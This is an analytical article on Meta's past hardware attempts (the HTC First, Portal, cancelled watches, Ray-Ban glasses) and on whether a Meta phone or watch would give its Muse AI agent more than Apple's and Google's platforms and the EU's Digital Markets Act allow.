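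A Meta phone would have helped only in proportion to the number of people who switched to it, although people often cite the episode as the reason Meta needs one. If one in twenty of the affected iPhone users had switched, Meta would have kept about $500 million of the $10 billion. A watch would have saved nothing, because its owner would still have used Instagram on an iPhone.

So App Tracking Transparency helps explain why Meta resents its position, but it is a weaker argument for building any particular device. Siegler thinks Meta's relations with Apple are improving now that Tim Cook no longer runs the company.

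### The HTC First and Facebook Home

Zuckerberg himself made a similar argument in September 2012, when he said publicly that a Facebook phone was the wrong strategy because even 10 million buyers would be only about 1% of Facebook's users.

Seven months later, Facebook launched something close to one, the HTC First. The Taiwanese company HTC made the phone, and the US carrier AT&T began selling it on 12 April 2013 for $99.99 with a two-year contract. It was a modest Android phone with a 4.3-inch screen. Its distinctive feature was Facebook Home, software that replaced the usual lock screen and home screen with a full-screen stream of friends' photos and posts. Messages from friends appeared as small round portraits floating over whatever app was open.

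According to IT之家, the contract price fell to 99 cents less than a month after the launch. The technology site BGR, citing an unnamed source, reported that AT&T had sold fewer than 15,000 units. Facebook and its partners then shelved the planned British launch.

Facebook Home was also unpopular with people who tried it on other phones. They downloaded it about a million times in the first month, but roughly half of those who rated it in Google's app store gave it one star. Home hid the widgets, folders and rows of favourite apps that Android users had spent time arranging. TechCrunch reported that Facebook had underestimated how much these mattered because many employees who tested Home normally carried iPhones.

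Even people who liked Home had little reason to buy the HTC First, since they could get Home free on several better phones from HTC and Samsung. People who disliked Home could turn it off and use the First as a plain Android phone. Some reviewers thought being able to do this was the best thing about the phone.

The HTC First ran Android and had Google's app store, so it didn't fail for lack of apps. But even if the phone had succeeded, Facebook would still have depended on Google.

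Siegler compares the phone to the Motorola ROKR, a 2005 phone that played songs from Apple's iTunes and came out two years before the iPhone. Facebook may have hoped its first attempt would lead to something like the iPhone, but it never released a second phone. Siegler thinks the failure "undoubtedly" led to Facebook's $2 billion purchase of the virtual-reality company Oculus in 2014. That is a strong claim, but it is supported by a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg justified spending on virtual reality by pointing to Facebook's weakness on phones.

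### Portal

Facebook next tried to build a device for the home, a market that neither Apple nor Google yet dominated. Fortune (2017) carried a Bloomberg report that the company was working on a video-chat device with a laptop-sized touchscreen and a smart camera, meant to make distant relatives feel as if they were in the same room. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected Facebook to announce it as early as spring 2018.

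That spring, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook reportedly delayed the announcement. It introduced Portal in October 2018, ten days after disclosing a separate security breach that affected tens of millions of accounts. This was a very bad time for Facebook to sell a camera for the kitchen.

The standard Portal had a 10-inch screen and cost $199, while the larger Portal+ had a 15.6-inch screen and cost $349. The camera followed people around the room and zoomed to keep them in the picture. Facebook included a lens cover and a button that turned off the camera and microphone, presumably because it expected people to worry about privacy. It then made those worries worse by telling reporters that it would not use Portal data for advertising, and correcting itself days later to say that it could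 use information such as how often people made calls.

Reviewers generally liked the camera and the video calls. Facebook brought out cheaper models in 2019, starting at $129, and the pandemic soon gave millions of people a reason to want one. Siegler recalls that Portal seemed to arrive at the right time before it faded away. Meta never published sales figures. In 2022 it decided to sell Portal only to businesses, then dropped the product in November as it laid off 11,000 people. Bosworth told staff that selling to businesses would have taken so long that "it felt like the wrong way to invest your time and money".

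Distrust clearly hurt Portal, but it was probably not the only reason the device failed. Portal's one strength was video calling, which people could already do on a phone, tablet or laptop. For most other requests it relied on Amazon's assistant, Alexa, and anyone who mainly wanted Alexa could buy a cheaper display from Amazon. According to the 2017 Fortune report, Facebook had planned to use its own voice assistant. It did not have one good enough to make people buy a device, a gap that Muse might now fill.

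### The watches

Meta has never sold a smartwatch, so most of what is known about its watch projects comes from unnamed sources.

In June 2021, The Verge reported that Facebook was working on a watch with two cameras, one on the front for video calls and one on the back that the wearer would use by taking the watch out of its frame. A year later, Bloomberg reported that Meta had stopped work on the watch, which it had planned to release in spring 2023 for about $349. The second camera had interfered with sensors that pick up electrical signals at the wrist, which Meta wanted to use to control other devices with small hand movements.

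MacRumors' *Meta Revives Smartwatch Plans to Take On Apple Watch* (2026) instead attributes the cancellation to wider spending cuts at Reality Labs, and adds that Meta had planned three models with cameras. Siegler's explanation is that Meta knew its watch could never work as well as an Apple Watch because Meta did not control the iPhone. Bosworth now says people had no good reason to choose Meta's watches over others.

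All four explanations could be true, since a company that needed to save money would naturally cancel a product with technical trouble and no obvious customers. But only Bosworth's explanation describes a problem that Muse would fix, and he gave it while promoting a Muse device.

By early 2026, Meta had revived its smartwatch project, which Wareable's *Meta’s smartwatch saga continues, with 'Project Malibu 2' slated for 2026* called "on-again, off-again". The new version was code-named Malibu 2, and 9to5Google's *Meta reportedly releasing more display glasses, health and AI-focused smartwatch* (2026) said it would focus on health tracking and Meta AI, the company's existing chatbot. Wareable also reported that internal Meta memos seen by Business Insider described Malibu 2 as a "limited edition" device for 2026.

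These reports came out at least six months before Meta announced Muse. If they are right, Meta had already found enough reason to restart work on the watch. Meta's managers may have known that Muse was coming, but Bosworth's account makes the agent sound more decisive than the order of events suggests.

In June, Tech Times' *Meta Smartwatch Due September 23* (2026) predicted that Meta would show the watch at Connect, the event where it later showed the Charm. On 20 November, a one-line newswire item, 东方财富网's *Meta已将其智能手表的大范围发布推迟至2027年 其目标是在2026年下半年销售1000万台可穿戴设备* (2026), reported that Meta had delayed the watch's wide release to 2027. The word "wide" may be important, because a small "limited edition" release in 2026 would be consistent with both reports, although Meta has less than four weeks left for one.

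| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Meta built several versions of a watch | Confirmed by Bosworth in December 2026 |
| Meta ended its watch work in November 2022 | Executives' remarks at a staff meeting that Reuters heard |
| Two cameras, a price of about $349 and a release in spring 2023 | Unnamed sources, reported by Bloomberg |
| Three models with cameras | Unnamed sources, reported by The Information and MacRumors |
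| Malibu 2, with health tracking and Meta AI | Unnamed sources, reported by The Information |
| A "limited edition" in 2026 | Internal memos seen by Business Insider |
| Wide release delayed to 2027 | Newswire item with no named source |

Meta already sells one wrist device, the Neural Band, which comes with its Ray-Ban Display glasses. The band reads muscle signals so that the wearer can control the glasses by pinching or swiping. It has no screen and does not tell the time. Tech Times expected the new watch to replace the band as the controller for the glasses and to work with both iPhones and Android phones.

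### The smart glasses

The glasses are Meta's one clear success outside virtual reality, but they also started badly. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, released the first model in 2021 for $299. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the companies had sold about 300,000 pairs by early 2023, but that fewer than 10% were in active use.

The second version came out in October 2023 at the same starting price, with a better camera and sound. Meta later added an AI assistant that could answer questions about what the wearer was looking at. EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than 7 million pairs of its Meta glasses in 2025, compared with about 2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined.

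That is the latest full-year figure. 东方财富网 reported that Meta had a target of 10 million wearable devices for the second half of 2026. To meet it, Meta would have to sell at nearly three times its average 2025 rate, though the second half includes Christmas and the target may cover more than glasses.

The glasses looked like ordinary Ray-Bans and let people take photos, listen to music and ask questions with both hands free, which phones and other companies' glasses did not do well at the time. Someone who never used the AI could still be happy with them as a camera and headphones. People, or at least enough of them, also seem to have become less worried about wearing a Meta camera than they were about having one in the kitchen.

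But the glasses still depend on a phone because they have no mobile connection of their own. When the wearer asks a question away from home, the glasses send it over Bluetooth to the Meta AI app on the phone, which passes it to Meta's servers and returns the answer. Calls and messages also go through the phone. If Apple or Google changed what that app could do in the background, the glasses would work better or worse as a result.

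Meta once planned to avoid this. Olson's *Meta's Glasses Roadmap; Pico's Consumer VR Beta; Niantic Introduces Peridot* summarised a 2022 report from The Verge about two designs. Hypernova was a simpler pair of glasses with a small display that would pair with a phone, while Nazare was a standalone pair that could place digital objects in the wearer's surroundings. The Verge also reported that Nazare would come with a wireless, phone-shaped unit to do some of the computing, so Meta was planning a phone-like device four years before Gurman asked about one.

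Meta released the simpler glasses as the $799 Ray-Ban Display in 2025, a year later than The Verge had expected. MacRumors reported that demand was high enough for Meta to delay selling them abroad. Meta has shown standalone glasses only as a prototype.

### Would Muse have made a difference?

Bosworth's argument is that earlier devices, or at least the watches, lacked a distinctive use, and that Muse supplies one. This is partly right.

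It fits the HTC First fairly well. Few people wanted their friends' photos on the lock screen, whereas millions have chosen to use Muse. But the phone also failed because its software was available free on better phones, and the same is true of Muse.

A new phone could also lack popular apps, a problem the HTC First avoided. If Meta used Google's version of Android, the phone would have all the usual apps, but Meta would still depend on Google. If it didn't, it could end up like Amazon, whose 2014 Fire Phone ran a modified Android without Google's apps. Amazon cut the contract price from $199 to 99 cents within two months and wrote off $170 million, mostly because of unsold phones and commitments to suppliers. Muse could make some missing apps less important, because it can do things like book a hotel through a website, but it can't replace a messaging app that all of someone's friends use.

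Portal would have benefited more, because a good assistant would have given people a reason to use it between video calls. Meta's staff now run Muse on their old Portals. But Muse may not overcome distrust of Meta, since it needs far more access to people's lives than Portal did, including their email and payment details. The 10 million people who have set Muse up evidently accept this, but they may not be typical. The most popular comments on MacRumors' February article about the watch came from readers who disliked Meta, and one pointed out that the company's habit of cancelling products made them risky to buy. Readers of an Apple news site aren't a representative sample, but Portal's owners would probably agree about the risk.

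Bosworth's case is weakest for the watch, the device he was talking about. Muse has been available on the Apple Watch since 9 November. According to MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026), people can text, dictate to or call it, and add a shortcut to it on the watch face. Because few people wear two watches, a Meta watch would have to replace the one its buyer already wears, whereas a Charm can go in a pocket next to an iPhone.

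An agent also doesn't change how Apple treats other companies' watches. *Pebble's Founder Is Pushing the Anti-Apple Watch* (Barr, 2026) reported a complaint by Eric Migicovsky, founder of the smartwatch company Pebble, that Apple makes it very hard for other companies' hardware to work with iMessage, Siri and the iPhone's other built-in features. Migicovsky is a competitor, but he knows the problem well because Pebble has sold watches to iPhone owners on and off for more than a decade. Meta could give its watch a 5G connection, as it did with the Charm, so that Muse would work without a phone, but the owner's iMessages would still be on the iPhone.

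Meta's glasses sold in the millions despite relying on iPhones and Android phones, partly because Apple had no competing glasses. For a Meta watch, Apple makes both the phone and the main competitor. An Apple Watch can already run Muse, but it can't control Meta's glasses with finger movements as the Neural Band does. That control might therefore be a better reason to buy a Meta watch than Muse.

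## What could Muse do on Meta's own device that it cannot do on Apple's or Google's?

On its own device, Meta could let Muse respond to a wake word, read incoming texts, see what is on the screen and operate other apps. Apple allows other companies' assistants almost none of this, and Google allows only part of it. But Muse does most of its tasks in Meta's cloud, and those tasks depend very little on the phone.

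### What Muse does on phones and watches now

On an iPhone or Android phone, Muse is mostly a chat with an agent in Meta's cloud. Meta has also built Muse into Instagram, Facebook and its other apps, as MacRumors noted.

Muse can read someone's email without using the email app on their phone, because Meta's servers can connect to the email provider's servers with the user's permission. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse also needs to connect to services such as calendars, finances, health and fitness, and smart-home apps. Rules for phone apps have little effect on connections between servers, although Google has some power over these connections because it runs Gmail and Google Calendar.

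The watch apps do less, and mainly take requests and approvals. The agent runs in Meta's cloud, so *Your Wear OS watch can now run Meta's Muse AI agent* (Mehta, 2026) can't be quite right in describing the watch as a control hub for tasks that run on the phone. The phone probably signs the user in and, for watches with no connection of their own, passes messages to and from the internet.

It is unclear whether Muse's watch apps work without the phone nearby. If the Apple Watch app doesn't, Apple's rules are probably not the reason. *Claude is now on Apple Watch* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can hold voice chats on the watch over Wi-Fi or mobile data without the iPhone nearby, once the owner has set it up. *How to Use Claude on Apple Watch* (Reyes, 2026) mentions a 14-day limit related to signing in on the iPhone, which may restrict this use slightly. Meta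 could presumably make Muse work the same way, which would remove one of the main reasons to buy a Charm.

### What Apple and Google allow

Apple and Google don't let one app freely read another's data or press its buttons. This protects people from malicious apps, but it also limits an assistant that is supposed to work across apps. Apple and Google can make exceptions for their own assistants.

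The quickest way to call an assistant is with a button or a wake word, such as "Hey Siri". Apple reserves the iPhone's side button for Siri except in Japan, where it began letting owners assign the button to another voice assistant in late 2025 because of a new competition law. Elsewhere, Muse's users can instead use the Action button on newer iPhones, which can open any app. Android users can choose a different default assistant and call it with a button or a swipe.

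Wake words are harder for an ordinary app to support, because it would have to keep the microphone running, which would drain the battery. A phone can listen for "Hey Google" all day because a small low-power chip does the listening while the main processor sleeps. Nibeaudeau (2026), in *A big win for Android interoperability*, complained that Google limited wake-word detection to its own assistant, Gemini. This was a practical problem for Nibeaudeau, who develops the Android app for Home Assistant, a program for controlling smart homes.

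According to Google's *Use Gemini on your smartwatch*, people can chat with Gemini on a watch when it is also the digital assistant on the connected phone. Someone who switched to another company's assistant on the phone would therefore seem to lose Gemini on the watch, which is a reason not to switch.

Running in the background matters less for Muse than for most assistants, because Muse keeps working in the cloud when the phone suspends its app. The iPhone suspends most apps soon after the user leaves them, with exceptions for things like playing music and giving directions. Android's limits are looser. These limits would matter if Muse had to follow what was happening on the phone, for example to suggest a restaurant while the user was chatting with a friend.

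A Meta phone would make the most difference with notifications and messages. An iPhone app can't read other apps' notifications or the owner's texts. It can prepare a text, but the owner has to press send. On Android, an app can read notifications if the owner turns on a special permission. It can read texts too, but Google's app store allows this only for a few kinds of app, such as the default messaging app or assistant. On its own phone, Meta would make these rules. If a school texted that it was closing early, Muse could offer to rearrange the afternoon, whereas an iPhone owner would first have to tell Muse about the text.

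Apple doesn't let one iPhone app press the buttons in another. Android has tools for people with disabilities that can do this, but Google's app store tightly limits their use for anything else. Google has also built a better method, called Computer Control, which operates an app in a separate virtual window while the owner does something else with the phone. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an explanation of the EU's new rules for Android, describes Computer Control as currently reserved for Google's own services.

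On its own phone, Meta could let Muse listen and speak during phone calls, for example to book a table at a restaurant that only takes bookings by phone. Neither Apple's nor Google's system normally lets an ordinary app do this. An iPhone app can bring up a number, but the owner has to confirm the call. An Android app can dial by itself if it has permission. Meta could also have Muse make the call from its servers, which would work whatever phone the user had.

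Controlling the operating system would add less for sensors and payments. With permission, apps on both systems can already use the camera, microphone and location, though access is limited when the app isn't open. Muse can pay online through Link from any device. Meta says Link's cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns applies to eligible purchases Muse makes, and that Meta will add Shop Pay. To pay at a till, the device itself has to communicate with the card reader. Apple has let other companies' apps do this in several countries since 2024, for a fee, and Android allows it too. A Meta phone would need its own agreements with banks and card companies, so at first it would probably be worse than an iPhone for paying in shops.

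### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platform owners, which it calls gatekeepers, to give competitors the same access to a phone's features as their own services have. If the law worked perfectly, Muse could get much of what a Meta phone would offer without Meta having to make one.

The European Commission, which enforces the law, decided on 16 July 2026 what Google must do for AI assistants. The decision covers 11 Android features, including wake words, the contents of the screen, live data from the microphone and camera, and control of other apps. In one of the Commission's examples, an assistant opens a food-delivery app, picks the owner's usual dish and fills in the address. Google must also let outside assistants carry out tasks in some of its own apps, such as Gmail, Maps and Messages. It must offer all this free on every manufacturer's Android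 phones, and the owner decides what each assistant can access.

The think tank Bruegel called the draft version "substantive and well-targeted" in its working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026). Google fiercely opposed the decision. It warned that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safety protections and risk a security catastrophe, according to Siddiqui's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). Google has a commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real, since an app that can read the screen and press buttons could do a lot of damage.

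Google does not have to open any of these features yet. It must open most of them in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, and it has until August 2028 to let people use several assistants' wake words at once.

Google may also require an assistant to pass certification for five of the features. These include operating other apps and reading the data they store on the phone, which are among Muse's main needs. Google must publish the final terms and start taking applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. If Meta applied on the first day, it could have an answer by the end of May.

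Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that certification gives Google back some of the control the European Commission meant to take away. For example, an assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and it is hard for a regulator to check whether Google is judging that fairly. Google could also temporarily suspend an assistant if it had consistent evidence of serious harm to users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not be left to choose who benefits. As safeguards, independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, and Google may not add commercial conditions. But the Commission also pointed out that this kind of procedure can't lead to fines, so it would have to open a separate case to fine Google for breaking the rules.

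With Apple, the argument is still about whether its new assistant should be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. When Apple introduced Siri AI in June 2026, it said it would not release it on those devices in the EU with iOS 27, although Europeans would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro. Apple blamed the DMA in a press release, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, saying that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI "while safely supporting other virtual assistants". Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported that there was no timeline for a European release.

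Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026) reported the next day that the Commission denied the law blocked Siri AI and said the delay was Apple's own decision. The dispute was still going in August, when Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) said that a Commission question-and-answer page gave a rather different account from Apple's. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that equal access can be slow to arrive, because a company can hold back a feature instead of sharing it.

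The DMA also doesn't help most of Muse's current users, because the United States and the UK, where Meta has launched Muse, are outside the EU. The United States has no equivalent law, but the UK's competition regulator gained powers over Apple's and Google's phone platforms in October 2025 and could eventually impose similar requirements.

A Meta phone would probably escape these rules even in Europe. The DMA generally applies to an operating system only once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a new phone would have far fewer. Meta could therefore reserve its phone's best features for Muse, even though it objects when Apple and Google do the same for their own assistants.

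### One errand on four devices

The rules affect ordinary errands less than one might expect. Suppose someone asks Muse to move Thursday's dental appointment to next week and pay a $50 deposit. Muse finds the appointment in the calendar, opens the dentist's website in its cloud browser, picks a free time, pays through Link and updates the calendar. Before accepting the change, the website texts the patient a code to check who they are.

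| Step | iPhone | Watch with the Muse app | Muse Charm | Hypothetical Meta phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Muse | Unlock the phone and open the Muse app | Open the Muse app | Press the button | Press a button or say a wake word |
| Get online | Wi-Fi or mobile data | The phone's connection, or perhaps the watch's own | Wi-Fi, 5G or the paired phone | Wi-Fi or mobile data |
| Find the appointment | Muse needs permission to read the calendar | Same | Same | Same |
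| Choose a new time | Muse uses the website from the cloud | Same | Same | Same |
| Enter the texted code | The owner copies it into Muse | The owner reads it and passes it on | The owner has to get out a phone | Muse reads it, if the owner allows this |
| Approve the deposit | In the app | On the watch or the phone | On the Charm | On the phone |
| Update the calendar | Muse needs permission to change it | Same | Same | Same |

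The watch's entry for the deposit is vague because, as Mehta wrote in November, Meta had not made clear whether people could confirm a payment on the watch.

The Meta phone saves its owner a few seconds at the start and a few more with the code. Muse might be able to read the code on an Android phone too, if Google let it read texts. It's also not obvious that Muse should read the code, since the dentist's website sends it to check that the patient is really there.

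The differences grow if the dentist has no online booking. An iPhone owner can tap the number Muse has found, but then has to do the talking. The Charm can't make ordinary calls, so its owner needs a phone. On a Meta phone, Muse could ring the surgery itself from the patient's own number, which the receptionist might recognise. But if Meta let Muse make calls from its servers, iPhone owners would get most of the same benefit.

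A Meta phone would have a bigger advantage with things that exist only on the phone, such as a parking app with no website or a group chat where friends are choosing a date for dinner.

### How an agent can use a service without an app

If Muse could do everything through the cloud, it wouldn't matter much which apps a Meta phone could run. The most reliable way for Muse to work through the cloud is a direct connection, in which a company's computers accept a set of requests from agents. A dentist's booking system might accept "list the free times next week" and "book this one". Muse then doesn't have to find the right buttons on a web page or risk misreading it. But each company has to build the connection and agree to let Muse use it, and a small dental practice is unlikely to do so unless its booking software comes with one.

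A browser in the cloud needs no agreement and works with most websites, so Muse has one. It fails when a website blocks visitors from data centres or asks them to prove that they are human. Some companies object to agents altogether. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, so losing access to a few large shops would make it much less useful.

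The third method is for the agent to operate an app as a person would, by looking at the screen and tapping. This can work with apps that have no website and no integration with Muse, but it is slower and gives the agent more chances to make mistakes.

Agents have become much better at operating phone apps. AndroidWorld, a test that Google researchers published in 2024, has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. At first, the best agent completed about 31% of them, compared with about 80% for people. By late 2025, several developers had reported scores above 90%.

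Agents scored lower on harder tests. In December 2025, researchers at Alibaba published MobileWorld, a set of 201 tasks. Many involve more than one app, and some leave out information that the agent has to ask the user for. The best agent completed 51.7%. Current models probably do much better after a year of progress, but real errands are more like MobileWorld's tasks than AndroidWorld's, because people forget to mention things and apps change their layouts or show unexpected pop-ups.

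Even a 90% success rate would be frustrating in daily use. An owner who gave Muse five errands a day would see one fail about every other day. A failed grocery list is a small nuisance, but a deposit paid for the wrong appointment takes a phone call to fix. So an agent that operates apps still needs to show its owner what it is about to do.

App makers can still block an agent when its developer controls the phone, as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, found in December 2025. It worked with the manufacturer ZTE on a phone whose assistant, Doubao, could operate other companies' apps through system-level access that Meta lacks. Within days, users reported trouble logging in to WeChat, China's main messaging app, when the assistant was operating it. ByteDance then switched off the assistant's use of WeChat and restricted it in banking apps and some games. American banks and shops could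 also block Muse from their apps.

Muse could also operate apps without Meta making a phone. Its virtual machine already has a browser, and Meta could add a virtual Android phone on which Muse installs and uses apps. In August 2025, the Chinese company Zhipu launched an agent with a phone in the cloud. Some apps wouldn't run on a virtual phone, and users would have to log in to each app again, but it would work for people with iPhones, even though Muse can't operate the apps on the iPhone itself.

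### Which operating system could Meta use?

Meta's easiest choice would be Android with Google's apps and services, as on Samsung's phones. The phone would launch with nearly every app people want. In return, Google requires manufacturers to pass compatibility tests and install a set of its apps.

Meta would have a good deal of freedom under this arrangement. The Commission's complaint about Android mainly concerns assistants that users install themselves. A manufacturer can build its own assistant into the system, with permissions that an ordinary app can't get. Samsung has long done this with Bixby, which has its own wake word. In September 2025, a US court also barred Google from requiring manufacturers to distribute Gemini in exchange for access to its app store, although Google has appealed. So Meta could probably sell a phone that had Google's app store and used Muse as its main assistant.

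But Meta doesn't have to make its own phone if another manufacturer can give Muse this access. In February 2026, Samsung announced that its Galaxy S26 phones would respond to "Hey Plex", a wake phrase for Perplexity's assistant. A similar agreement for Muse would reach far more people than a first Meta phone could. Samsung would want something in return and could end the agreement later, but the agreement would still cost Meta much less than developing a phone.

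Meta's second option is the open-source version of Android, which anyone may use and change without Google's permission. Meta already uses a modified version in its Quest headsets. Portal also ran a version of Android, which is presumably why Meta's staff could load Muse onto their old Portals.

A phone running open-source Android would lack Google's services, which many apps rely on to deliver notifications, show maps or check that the phone is secure. Some banking apps won't run without them. Meta would have to build replacements and persuade developers to use them. Huawei, which had far more experience making phones, lost most of its sales outside China after US restrictions cut it off from Google's apps in 2019. Amazon's Fire Phone also lacked Google's apps and services.

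The last option is a device with no app store, which would in effect be a larger Charm. Meta could put Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and a browser on it, and leave everything else to Muse. This would work better in the many countries where WhatsApp alone would cover most messaging than in the United States, where more people rely on ordinary texts and iMessage.

Meta would have to provide security updates for years, whichever system it chose. People replacing an ordinary phone would also expect full phone service, repairs, contactless payments, and a way to move their photos and contacts. None of this involves much AI, and Meta has less experience with most of it than Apple or Samsung.

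A device without an app store would need the least of this work. But its owner would probably still keep all their texts and apps on an ordinary phone, where Apple's or Google's rules would apply. To free Muse from those rules, Meta would have to make a phone good enough to replace an iPhone.

### What a watch would need

A watch could work with any of these systems, because people don't expect many apps on one, but it has other difficulties, including battery life. The Charm can sit idle in a bag for most of the day. A watch has to measure its wearer's heart rate and light up whenever they look at it, using a battery small enough to be comfortable on the wrist. Apple claimed 24 hours of battery life for its 2025 Series 11 watch, after years of work on its own chips.

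A watch built around Muse wouldn't need a fast processor, which would save power. But it would have to send each request over a radio, and talking to Muse for half an hour over 5G would use much more power than reading a few notifications. Listening for a wake word all day would require a low-power chip like the ones in phones.

Health sensors might be the best reason for Meta to make the watch itself. Muse can already use health and fitness data from services its user connects, and Meta gives the example of adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. With its own sensors, Meta would decide what to measure and how quickly Muse received the data, so Muse could suggest an easier run the morning after the user slept badly. An Apple Watch collects similar data, but Meta can use it only through Apple's health software and with the owner's permission. Some measurements would take time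 to bring to market. In the United States, a watch that checks for an irregular heartbeat needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which Apple first obtained in 2018.

Many American buyers would want to pair the watch with an iPhone. Apple has long let Bluetooth accessories, including other companies' watches, show the iPhone's notifications, so a Meta watch could receive notifications that Muse's own iPhone app isn't allowed to read. The watch could then pass them, including the one for the school's text, to Muse in the cloud. Apple might well object, and it could change its rules to prevent this.

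A Meta watch should be able to do somewhat more with an iPhone in the EU. In March 2025, the European Commission told Apple to open several iPhone features to other companies' watches and headphones, including easier pairing and, by June 2026, fuller notifications. Apple has challenged the decision in court and offers most of these features only in the EU. A Meta watch would therefore work best with an iPhone in the EU, where Meta hasn't yet launched Muse.

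## How would Meta compete with Apple and Google?

Meta would compete by offering Muse on as many devices as possible, including Apple's and Google's, and by selling its own hardware cheaply in the hope of earning money from the agent later. This strategy makes sense for a company with a popular agent and no phone business. But nearly everyone who uses Muse carries a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software, and both companies have their own assistants.

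### Three strategies

Apple builds its range around the iPhone. An Apple Watch works only with an iPhone, so anyone who likes the watch has a good reason to buy another iPhone. Google makes Pixel phones, but it relies mainly on other manufacturers, especially Samsung, to distribute Android and its Gemini assistant. Meta's "constellation" has no central device and for now depends on iPhones and Android phones.

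| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Siri | Gemini | Muse |
| Where people use it | Apple's own devices | Android phones and Wear OS watches from many manufacturers, and an iPhone app | Apps on other companies' phones and watches, WhatsApp, the web and the Charm |
| Who makes the devices | Apple | Mostly partners | Mostly Apple and Android manufacturers |
| Main source of money | Selling devices, then commissions and subscriptions | Adverts, especially in search | Adverts in its apps, with fees on Muse's purchases planned |

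Almost every smartphone outside China runs Apple's or Google's operating system. Meta would be starting from nothing in phones, and it has never sold a smartwatch.

Meta does have a small opening in watches. Google's Wear OS watches work only with Android phones, just as Apple's work only with iPhones, so people who switch between the two have to replace their watch too. A Meta watch that worked with both would spare them the expense. But most people stay with the same kind of phone, and Garmin already sells watches that work with either.

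### How strong are Siri and Gemini?

Apple's and Google's assistants have better access to the phone than Muse does. Both can use wake words, and Gemini can also control other apps. Muse is better suited to long tasks on websites, such as negotiating a bill, because it keeps working in the cloud.

Apple seems weaker than Google in AI, and it relies on competitors. According to a Chinese analysis, 华尔街见闻's *苹果和Meta和好了，是AI逼的*, Apple has built OpenAI's and Google's models into Siri and Apple Intelligence, its wider set of AI features.

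Apple's own management appears to want faster progress on AI. In November, Levytam (2026) reported in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* that chief executive John Ternus had pressed Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, for a more ambitious AI roadmap. Mike Rockwell, the head of Siri engineering, was reportedly considering his future. These reports describe private conversations and are weak evidence of how well Siri works, but Ternus would have had less reason to ask for more if he had been happy with Apple's progress.

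Bosworth told Gurman that Apple trails its competitors in data, computing resources, talent and models, according to EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation* (2026). He may well be right, but Apple has less need for a good model of its own if it can use someone else's. In July, Bosworth told Kantrowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Big Technology, that a state-of-the-art model was very important, "but having that alone doesn't mean you win". He said a company also needed a product, distribution and a good consumer experience, and he thought Meta's advantage was having all four. Apple already has excellent distribution, and it is much easier to buy a model than a phone business.

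Google is probably the more dangerous competitor for Muse. It develops its own models and controls Android, so it can improve Gemini and Gemini's access to the phone together. Apple has to negotiate with a supplier for some of its model technology, and Meta has to ask the operating system's owner for access to the phone.

### How much are Meta's advantages worth?

Meta's biggest advantage is Muse's early popularity. But Apple and Google can give their users a better assistant through a software update, with no app to download or device to buy. Muse's users would then have to decide whether they still wanted a separate agent. Some would stay because Muse already has information about their habits and access to their accounts, and setting up another assistant would be tedious. Meta therefore has a good reason to move quickly while Siri is still catching up.

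Meta can also promote Muse to a very large audience on apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Its apps had 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, and the 10 million people who had set up Muse equaled less than 0.3% of that number. It is much less clear that this audience helps Meta sell hardware, since Facebook already had more than a billion users when the HTC First failed.

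Meta's smart glasses have sold in the millions and given the company experience in making something people want to wear. They would do little to help Meta sell a phone, though, because their owners already have phones that work with them. Those customers would have more reason to buy a watch that controlled the glasses. The Ray-Ban name also helped sell the glasses, probably by reassuring some people who would not have bought a pair with Facebook's name on them. Meta could look for a similar partner among watch brands.

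Meta is willing to sell devices cheaply, which is harder for Apple to match because Apple expects to make a profit on its devices. Google is less vulnerable because it offers Android to manufacturers free and earns its money elsewhere. But a low price alone doesn't create demand. The HTC First and Portal were both discontinued even though their prices had fallen sharply.

### How serious are the disadvantages?

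The lack of an app store would be a serious problem for a full smartphone but a minor one for a device like the Charm, because Muse can often use a website instead of an app.

Meta has fewer relationships with shops and mobile carriers than Apple or Samsung. Carriers matter especially in the United States, where many people get a new phone through a monthly payment plan or a trade-in and may never see the full price. Meta already works with Verizon, which supplies the Charm's connection, and EssilorLuxottica, whose opticians sell the glasses. An optician is an unusual place to buy a phone, but a reasonable place to try on a watch that works with the glasses.

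Siri and Gemini also have the advantage of being on a phone when someone first turns it on, and most people never change a default. But Muse's growth suggests this advantage is limited, since millions of people set up another assistant even though Siri has been on iPhones since 2011. Defaults probably matter most when the alternatives are about equally good, so Meta's disadvantage would grow if Siri improved.

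Public distrust may be Meta's hardest problem, because a better product alone can't fix it. Muse's users evidently trust it, but to sell a phone or watch, Meta would also have to win the trust of some people who have never tried Muse.

### Are Meta and Apple becoming friends?

Bloomberg published a second article from Gurman's interview on 3 December, about Meta's relationship with Apple. According to 新浪网's *Meta称与苹果关系逐渐缓和，认为苹果AI布局落后为双方合作创造机会* (2026), Bosworth said the long-strained relationship was easing day by day. He thinks Apple once had little reason to work with other companies because it led the industry, but its difficulties in AI have made it more open to them. He wants the two companies to cooperate in several areas while continuing to compete.

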